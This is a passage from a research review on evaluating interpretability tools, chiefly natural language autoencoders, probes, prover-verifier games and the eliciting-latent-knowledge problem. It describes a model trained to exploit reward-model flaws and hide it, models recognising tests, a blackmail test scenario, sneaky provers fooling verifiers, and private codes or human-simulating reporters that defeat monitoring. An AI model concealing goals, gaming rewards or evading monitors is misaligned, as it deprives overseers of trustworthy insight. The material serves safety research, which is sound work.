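The most obvious worry is that the verbalizer and reconstructor share a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by altering the texts before the reconstructor received them. Paraphrasing a text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening a text to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but that removes information as well as wording.

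These results rule out a code that depends on exact words or their order, but not one that depends on meanings. If the pair used "market" to stand for something unrelated to markets, the French word "marché" would probably work just as well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had a smaller Claude model split the texts into claims about the input and check each one. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text correctly identified the subject but named a source the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred in the texts for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

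Deleting a true claim from a text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. Both differences were noisy, so the effect of deleting a single claim is only weak evidence of whether it is true. FVE kept rising throughout training, but false claims stayed about as common and the writing got worse.

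The texts did become more informative by another measure. Five tests checked whether a reader could recover known facts from them, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose with FVE, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on one test). But FVE is a poor guide to which NLA produces more informative texts. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests.

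### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies the right activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. Suppose a text says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the activation from the mention of those words alone. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds nothing to the score, and replacing it with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new words changed the reconstruction.

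They contrast this with an experiment on a Claude model that had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the replacement should have had no effect. A reconstructor can't perform this test, because it never predicts what the target model will do.

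Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret the deletion results. All the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment didn't test claims about the model's reasoning. A false claim related to the passage also helps reconstruction more than an unrelated one, which we would expect if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the right activation. On this reading, true claims help because they are usually the closest. If reconstruction rewarded truth itself, false claims should also have become rarer during training.

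Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their own intervention on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The NLA's text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in that text, altered related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the model's real one. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but the method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

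This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into vectors that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that the original text was true, because a push towards "mouse" might make the model mention mice whatever it had been planning. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's text and applied the resulting difference to the activation, odd answers became much more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers as the new goal. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may respond to the edit as it would to a new instruction. In that case the activation affects the choice, but it is still unclear whether the activation represents a belief about rewards. The original behaviour was also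 fragile and did not recur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in texts from a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The method changes one specific claim to a false alternative, leaves everything else alone, and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The score is

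(cosine similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average similarity between a rebuilt activation and the wrong original. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect.

The unedited texts scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 specific claims Dingeto tested. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with a threshold of 0.10. This measurement required very precise edits. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding text too, which made about seven times as many claims seem to affect the score.

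The 2% is a lower bound. In a control, a related test looked for a topic that the activation was known to encode and detected it only 28% of the time. NLA texts also tend to repeat information, as the text for the couplet did when it mentioned the rabbit more than once, so changing one mention may leave enough others for the reconstructor to use.

Dingeto also altered whole texts, which shows what the score does depend on.

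| Change to the text | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The content words as a group are essential to the score, but most specific claims hardly affect it individually. Dingeto concludes that the score reflects the gist of the input. The verbalizer isn't necessarily the cause. Linear probes also recovered the gist from a single activation about three times as well as specific facts, at roughly 18% and 6% after correcting for chance. If the activation doesn't hold a detail in a usable form, whether the text gets that detail right should have little effect on the reconstruction.

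Two attempts to train the verbalizer to make claims that the reconstruction depends on did not help. Both raised the score used as the reward, mainly because the verbalizer learned to restructure its sentences, but the share of claims that passed the original test stayed about the same.

### Private codes with known ground truth

It is hard to establish everything an activation holds for ordinary text, so Dingeto also trained small language models on artificial stories. In one version, each story filled five slots in a template: name, place, object, activity and ending. Dingeto took the activation after the model had read only the first three, so the activation could not contain the activity or the ending. An NLA trained on these activations still filled in all five slots.

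In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's text, which scored 0.94, described Mia at the market with a mirror, later painting and finding a shell.

| Word in the text | Correct word | Loss of score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

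The reconstruction depends on three false words and hardly at all on the only true one. The verbalizer and reconstructor apparently used a shared code in which "market", "mirror" and "paint" stood for something other than their usual meanings. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs, across two kinds of story.

To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto passed the same texts to an independent reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's output. In slots that carried a code, the share of words that mattered to the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True words that had mattered before still did, so the drop wasn't simply due to a weaker reconstructor. The pattern also held when the independent reconstructor was trained on differently phrased descriptions.

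It is uncertain how far this applies to large NLAs. A template with five slots and a few dozen possible words gives the pair very little room to describe an activation of 256 numbers accurately, which may lead it to use words as codes. A large NLA has more room because it can write several paragraphs, but nobody can check its texts against a complete list of what the activation holds.

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model with extra linear predictors that make chosen facts easy to read from its activations. For the resulting story models, the NLAs' texts gave those facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. In Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text, the share of stated words that were true rose from 6% to about 45%. The method can help a finished model only if someone trains it further, and it protects only the chosen facts. Most of the benefit disappeared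 within 250 steps when training continued without the extra predictors.

The same experiments on Pythia show that the reconstruction score is a weak defense against deliberate deception. Replacing a true word with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173, but the best-chosen false word lowered it by only 0.022. Linear probes on the specially trained model still separated true words from these false ones, with an AUROC of 0.952, while probes on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

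### Why no reconstruction score can guarantee truth

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that the problem doesn't depend on any particular NLA. Let *V* be the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, so that an activation *h* becomes the text *V*(*h*) and then the rebuilt activation *R*(*V*(*h*)). Let *σ* be any reversible way of rewriting texts, for example exchanging "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Now build a second NLA whose verbalizer applies *σ* to everything it writes and whose reconstructor undoes *σ* before it starts. Its rebuilt activation is

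*R*(*σ*⁻¹(*σ*(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

The two NLAs rebuild every activation identically, so they have the same FVE. But wherever the first correctly mentions a trademark, the second mentions a copyright. A person who reads the texts at face value would be misled by the second, and couldn't tell from the FVE, however high, which NLA they had.

The proof shows that such NLAs are possible, but not that training produces them. The warm start and the penalty favour ordinary English, and Denamganaï accepts that FVE and truth might still be correlated among the NLAs people train.

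An experiment that Denamganaï cites suggests that the text needn't be true. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with normal warm-start texts and one with deliberately implausible texts. After reinforcement learning, their FVEs were 0.70 and 0.68, but a language-model judge found 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the first figure from 21% and raised the second from 0.08%. The texts' plausibility therefore came mainly from the warm start, and training for reconstruction removed much of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't see such a decline in their larger models, though false claims didn't become rarer either.

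### Telling a true account from a near miss

Even a text with many false claims might help a reader choose between competing accounts of what a model was processing. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs on 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of its topic, its general character, and what the user and the assistant did. It then produced up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A grader had to rank the true account above the false versions, using the NLA's text for one activation near the end of the conversation. The score is the share of false versions that the grader ranked below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5.

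The rivals are all edits of the true account, so a grader may be able to identify the true account from the set alone. Denamganaï therefore ran a shuffled control, in which the grader received evidence from another conversation. With Qwen's texts, a language-model judge scored 0.615, compared with 0.563 in the control. The judge therefore closed (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or about 12%, of the gap between the control and a perfect ranking.

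In an easier test, the false accounts were accurate descriptions of other conversations. The table gives the results for Qwen. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account so that a grader can't recognise it by its wording.

| Grader and its evidence | Score, other conversations | Score, altered claims | Gap closed, altered claims | Gap closed, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
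| Judge, NLA text | 0.857 | 0.615 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, NLA text | 0.786 | 0.526 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, NLA text | 0.806 | 0.445 | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Linear probe, activation | 0.857 | 0.658 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The NLA's text is usually enough to identify the conversation an activation came from, but it helps very little in telling a true account from a similar false one. With Gemma's texts, the judge closed about 25% of the gap, twice as much as with Qwen's but far less than with the transcript. The reconstructors and the probe seem to do slightly better than the judge, but when the true account is reworded, none of their gains is distinguishable from zero.

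The transcript's result is near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only rival accounts that another judge had rejected after reading the same transcript. A more serious limitation is that a single activation near the end of a long conversation may not hold the details that separate the accounts. The linear probe doesn't settle this, because it predicts a general summary vector of the transcript and so may be too weak a grader to find specific facts. People who use NLAs also normally read the texts for many tokens rather than one.

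Private codes don't explain why both NLAs separated the accounts poorly, because only Gemma's seems to have one. Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, yet it closed as much of the gap on Qwen's texts as Qwen's own reconstructor did. On Gemma's texts, Gemma's reconstructor closed 12 points more of the gap than Qwen's did. This advantage reversed when the true account was paraphrased, and Denamganaï can't explain why.

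Denamganaï's other experiment avoids the doubt about what the activation holds. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer, and in others the model would have given the same answer without it. The transcripts look alike, so distinguishing the cases from the model's outputs requires a second run without the hint. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could partly distinguish them, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma. But none of the NLAs' 1,095 texts for that position mentioned a hint, and graders that read them closed at most 8% of the gap.

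Here the activation did contain relevant information, and the NLA left it out. An auditor would most want an NLA for this kind of information, because the transcript doesn't provide it. However, Denamganaï chose the position where the probe worked best and read the NLA's texts only there, so texts at other positions might have mentioned the hint.

### More reconstruction, less useful text

Bazzani and Mossing measured whether NLAs become more useful to auditors as they train. They trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B, using four recipes with three random seeds each, and tested them at intervals over 500 steps. Scores on every test improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but the test scores went in different directions.

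- The NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model had been trained to hide, and at describing a concept that researchers had added to the activations.
- They stopped improving at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and at revealing a blogger's age group.
- They got worse at revealing when a piece of prose was written, and at naming a plausible technique behind a mathematical answer that Qwen gave without written working.

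Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer gradually replaces some useful information because it contributes less to reconstruction than other information would. The text has limited room, and the verbalizer is rewarded for rebuilding the activation at one layer. Where a score stays level, the activation may contain nothing more to report, or the property may be hard to infer even from the document, as with the blogger's age.

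The researchers also tried to reduce false claims directly. For the last 50 steps of training, a language-model judge rewarded claims that were verifiably true of the input and penalised false ones. This made the texts substantially more accurate with little harm to most other scores, although the NLAs became less sensitive to added concepts. When the researchers used the judge throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges. The judge can only check claims against the input, so this method does not directly ensure that claims about the model's plans or beliefs are true.

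### The audits in which NLAs helped

Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic has evidence that NLAs help in practice. The clearest test is an auditing game with a known answer. Researchers trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws in the models that score AI answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these flaws and conceal doing so. Its odd habits included adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor won if it discovered the habits' shared motive.

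According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data, while auditors with other tools won less than 3%. The NLA's texts sometimes mentioned the Oxford study by name, although the NLA wasn't trained on the documents about it.

However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. Giving it activations from an unrelated model would show how often it mentions the study unprompted. For an auditor of this model, it may not matter whether the knowledge came from the activations or the verbalizer's weights, since either would expose the motive. The result also depended on the layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one where earlier work had found a relevant feature, and NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive. When auditors could search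 the documents from the first stage of training, the search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

The researchers also used the NLA's texts to measure how often Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested. They took the texts for 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as aware if any of the texts indicated a test. They counted 16% of responses as aware on a test of destructive coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a programming benchmark), and less than 1% in real conversations.

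The percentages are hard to interpret by themselves because a mention of a test in any one of 50 texts is enough to count. If the texts were independent, a rate of 16% would require only about one text in 290 to mention a test. The comparison with real conversations is more informative, because the same procedure almost never flagged them. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

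Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that an activation that only recorded how artificial a prompt was would respond to all these changes in the same way, so the results don't show that the model believes it is being tested. The NLA's texts can also omit awareness that the model has expressed in writing. In a test where Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the NLA's texts for the neighbouring tokens didn't mention this.

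Evidence from outside the NLA supports some of the strongest cases. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA's texts referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, which might otherwise have been the cue. The researchers suspected that in some training examples someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language, and they found such examples. As with the other published cases, a language model might have guessed this cause from a description of the behaviour, but the training data confirmed it.

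These successes are compatible with the poor results on single claims. An auditor who reads hundreds of texts can notice that Russian keeps coming up, even if most of the details are wrong, and then look for evidence elsewhere. Anthropic recommends using NLAs this way, reading for themes and checking them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best where it is least needed. Researchers could search the training data for mistranslated examples, and they knew the hidden motive in the auditing game because they had planted it. With a deployed model that might be hiding a goal, they would have no such answer to compare with the text.

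## How strong should a grader be, and what should be reported with its score?

An auditor with no known answer to check an interpretation against has to rely largely on the interpretation's score. How far to trust that score depends on how strong the grader is, and researchers disagree about how strong it should be. Some have argued for the simplest grader that works, others for the strongest one available, one as strong as the part of the network that reads the activation, or one as strong as the person or system that will use the explanation.

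### Simple graders and strong ones

The best argument for a simple grader is that it can contribute little of its own to the score. Some graders learn no parameters. Belinkov describes methods that measure the distances between a network's activations for the words of a sentence and pass them to a standard parsing algorithm, which produces a grammatical tree. Such a grader can't memorise labels because it is never given any, though the tree still depends partly on the parsing algorithm.

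The main weakness of a simple grader is that it finds only what the network stores in a simple form. Linear probes had trouble with black and white Othello discs for this reason. Alain and Bengio used linear probes because a network's last layer is linear, but that reason doesn't apply in the middle of the network, where the layers that take the activations as input aren't linear.

A strong grader is useful because it gives the closest estimate of the information in an activation. Its main weakness is that, if its capacity is unlimited, it gives the same score to every network that preserves the information in its input.

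It can also be hard to tell which grader is stronger. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tests whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, keeps track of spatial relations. An MLP probe scored up to 0.214 on the early layers, about the same as the 0.218 it scored on a bare list of the words in the input. But a linear probe scored 0.359 on the word list, higher than either probe scored on any layer. Researchers should therefore grade a baseline with whichever probe scores highest on it, even if that is the simpler one.

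*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which rebuilds a network's inputs from its activations, makes such comparisons more reliable by first solving for the best linear decoder exactly, then extending it with MLPs of several sizes. Each larger decoder starts from the linear solution, so it is less likely to look worse than the linear one just because its training went badly.

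### Copying the part of the network that reads the activation

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the activation. The probe's score then estimates how much information that component could use. A linear probe on the last layer is a special case.

Their experiment copies an attention head, which decides how much each word should draw on each other word. For words *i* and *j* with activations *r_i* and *r_j*, a head computes

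*α_ij* = (*K r_i*) · (*Q r_j*)

where *K* and *Q* are learned matrices, and turns these numbers into positive weights *w_ij* that add up to 1 for each word *i*. The probe has the same form, but its matrices start out random and learn from sentences with known grammatical trees. It treats a large weight as a sign of a grammatical link and gives each tree a probability:

*p*(tree) = product of the tree's weights / sum of the same product over all possible trees

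Suppose a two-word sentence has two possible trees. The links in the right tree have weights of 0.8 and 0.9, and those in the wrong tree have weights of 0.2 and 0.1. The right tree then gets a probability of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or 97%.

Pimentel and colleagues estimate that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The probe could extract 28.0 bits (90%) from BERT's best layer, 27.7 bits (89%) from that of ALBERT, a related model, and 25.5 bits (82%) from RoBERTa's. The result didn't hold for an untrained transformer of the same design as BERT. A more restricted probe, which uses one matrix for both *K* and *Q*, extracted at most 23 bits. A researcher who preferred that simpler probe would have missed about 5 bits that an attention head could use. (The figure of 31.2 bits comes from a deep network trained to predict the trees. If that network missed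 something, the percentages are too high.)

The main weakness is that a component may not use all the information it could. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights of BERT's attention heads into the same formula, none of the heads produced trees that closely resembled the correct ones. The heads might each use part of the information, but the experiment can't show whether they do. The probe's score is only an upper limit on what a real head extracts.

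The score also depends on which component the researcher copies. An attention head is only one of the parts that take an activation as input, and all the later layers together are far more powerful than a single head. A grader that copied all of those layers would be nearly as strong as the strongest one available.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also starts from the network's architecture but does not copy any of its components. It argues that the network's final readout determines which changes of coordinates a family of probes must tolerate.

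### Matching the reader

The argument for matching the grader to the reader is that if a powerful simulator can use an explanation the intended reader can't follow, the explanation's score is too high for that reader's purposes. When the reader is a person, researchers usually test with a language model instead.

The best evidence on how strong such a stand-in should be comes from prover–verifier games, which concern written solutions to problems rather than interpretations of activations. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-family models and school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check. They then tried a prover–verifier game.

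1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role for wrong ones that the verifier accepts.
3. The researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, and play another round.

People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. So text that a small model can check also seems easier for people to check.

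The size of the verifier mattered. The table compares verifiers by the computing power used to train them, as a share of the prover's.

| Verifier relative to prover | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and solutions that are hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The helpful prover improves and the verifier gets harder to fool |
| Equal | A strong prover, but solutions that are hard to follow and a verifier that gets no harder to fool |

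Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't judge the solutions at all, while a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. Their main tests with people used the run in which the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, so those tests don't show how people's accuracy changes with the verifier's size.

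The helpful prover in the game solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by training one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. On school mathematics, the solver got 57.0% of answers right and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, while a single prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

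Their main verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and their solver 7 billion. In a preliminary run with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, the solutions became only slightly easier to follow. That verifier was a fourteenth of the solver's size, whereas a ratio of one thousandth had worked with GPT-4 models. The first ratio compares parameters and the second compares training compute, but together they suggest that no fixed ratio is right and that the verifier has to be capable of checking the problem.

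Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, found the same with models they didn't train for the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered graduate-level science questions, and a smaller verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged its reasoning. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without Sonnet changing them. Of these, 84.2% were correct, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects, accepted answers lost this advantage with some weaker pairs of models and could even be less accurate than rejected ones. The researchers attribute this to verifiers that lacked the necessary knowledge.

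The choice among weak readers may matter less. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small language models the opening parts of solutions by 12 larger ones and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. The two readers gave similar rankings of the 12 models (rank correlation 0.90). More accurate models tended to write somewhat less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked second to last for helpfulness, although another of the better models ranked first. Both readers were language models, so a person might rank the solutions differently.

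The main weakness of matching the grader to the reader is that a text can be easy to check without being true of the network. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify an answer, from an account of how the model reached it. In Kim and Lee's system, for example, the second model has to keep the solver's final answer, but its reward doesn't require it to describe the solver's reasoning. A grader matched to the reader measures whether the reader can use a text, so a claim about the network still needs other evidence.

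### When a reporter learns what people would believe

A grader matched to a person also shares that person's mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the resulting problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what a security camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a convincing fake picture of it. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, since it correctly forecasts the fake picture.

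To extract that knowledge, the researchers add a reporter, a model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A verbalizer does much the same thing. People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for them to know the answer, and two quite different reporters would answer all of those cases correctly.

- A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and puts that into words.
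- A human simulator takes the video that the predictor forecasts and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

If a thief fools the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. Scores on the training cases can't distinguish the two unless the labellers made a mistake, in which case the simulator scores higher.

Christiano and colleagues therefore considered penalties on how a reporter works. They looked for a counterexample to each penalty, a possible situation in which the penalty would still favour the simulator.

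A penalty on complexity may favor the translator when the predictor is small but the simulator when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a description of how the predictor represents each concept. That description may grow with the predictor, whereas the simulator's size is fixed. Suppose it takes 1,000 units to describe the simulator, and one unit per 100 parts of the predictor to describe the translator. The translator then takes 100 units if the predictor has 10,000 parts, which is less than the simulator, but 10,000 units if the predictor has a million parts, which is more.

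A penalty on computation should help because a simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning on every case, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. The counterexample combines a predictor so large that even looking things up takes a lot of computation with training cases that a person could reason through with little. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive, because a well-chosen set of hard training cases might still give the translator an advantage.

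"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers a penalty for relying on the last steps of the predictor's computation. A simulator seems to need the finished video, whereas a translator could stop as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. But sometimes the predictor can work out what people will believe before it can work out where the diamond will be. For example, a thief might tamper with the camera and then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, it is certain that people will think the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether it will be. A reporter that answers as soon as it can be sure of either will say that the diamond is safe.

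Another idea was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator seems to ignore most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that defeats this too. It uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers then depend on the state without describing it, as an NLA's text can depend on an activation through a private code.

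These worst cases show that limiting capacity isn't always a safeguard, though they don't show that training would produce a simulator. A small probe is less able to do the network's computation itself, but a small reporter may be the one that imitates people.

### Two layers and two rankings

Since each of the four answers has a serious weakness, a researcher can also report scores for graders of several strengths. Suppose a linear probe scores 70% on layer A and 88% on layer B, while an MLP probe scores 95% and 92%. A researcher who used only the linear probe would rank B well above A, but one who used only the MLP would rank A higher. Scores from smaller MLPs can fill in the capacity curve, which shows the score at each grader strength.

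| Probe | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 70% | 88% |
| MLP, 4 hidden units | 80% | 90% |
| MLP, 16 hidden units | 91% | 91% |
| MLP, 256 hidden units | 95% | 92% |

Both rankings can be right. If B is the later layer, the network may have converted the information into a form that a weighted sum can use, losing a little of it in the process. B is then better for a linear readout, although A holds slightly more information.

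The curve also needs a control. Layer A gains 25 points between the smallest and largest probes. If the same probes gain only 2 points on a control task, memorising explains little of layer A's gain. But if they gain 50, memorising could explain all of it, and A's 3-point lead would mean very little. Even if the control score stays flat, the MLP may be computing the property itself, as it can with XOR.

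*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a curve of this kind for a model that controls robots. The probes are MLPs of increasing width that predict how much of a task remains. Each width is trained once with the true labels and once with shuffled ones, to test whether extra width helps more with the true labels. Because the labels are shuffled example by example, this test can reveal memorising only on the probes' own training examples.

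Reversals like the one in the table seem uncommon. Belinkov mentions earlier studies in which more complex probes scored higher but ranked representations in much the same order. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA sequences, compared linear probes with MLPs on 11 models and 13 tasks. The MLPs scored 0.011 higher on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the rankings barely changed. The largest gain for any model was 0.052, which didn't change its rank. If a ranking is the same at every strength on the curve, there is no need to argue over which strength is right, so it is worth doing the extra runs to check.

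### What to report with the score

To interpret a score, other researchers need to know the grader's design, how much data it trained on, what earlier training it had, and what other inputs it received. They also need to know what the grader, or a comparable one, scores without the interpretation. A weak control can make a score look good, as the word list in the CLIP study would have done if the researchers had tested it only with an MLP.

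Each control also covers only one way of scoring well. Selectivity detects memorised words but not a simulator's knowledge of contracts. Chen's explanation-free rules detect clues in the test items but not a private code between a verbalizer and its reconstructor. Detecting such a code requires an independent reconstructor. Prover–verifier games may have a similar problem. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly (again in a flawed pilot study). An outside reader therefore needs to check any progress made by two models that train against each other.

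| How a grader can score well alone | Control that detects it | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising labels | Random labels fixed per word | Probes that compute the property, as with XOR; properties of whole sentences |
| Prior knowledge | No explanation, or one from another feature or model | Explanations that only reveal the task, for example by naming the classes |
| Cues in test items | The best rule that ignores the explanation | Cues that nobody has thought of |
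| Joint training | An independently trained reconstructor or reader | False claims that hardly affect the score |
| Seeing the input | The best grader that gets only the input | Whether the network uses the information that the activation adds |
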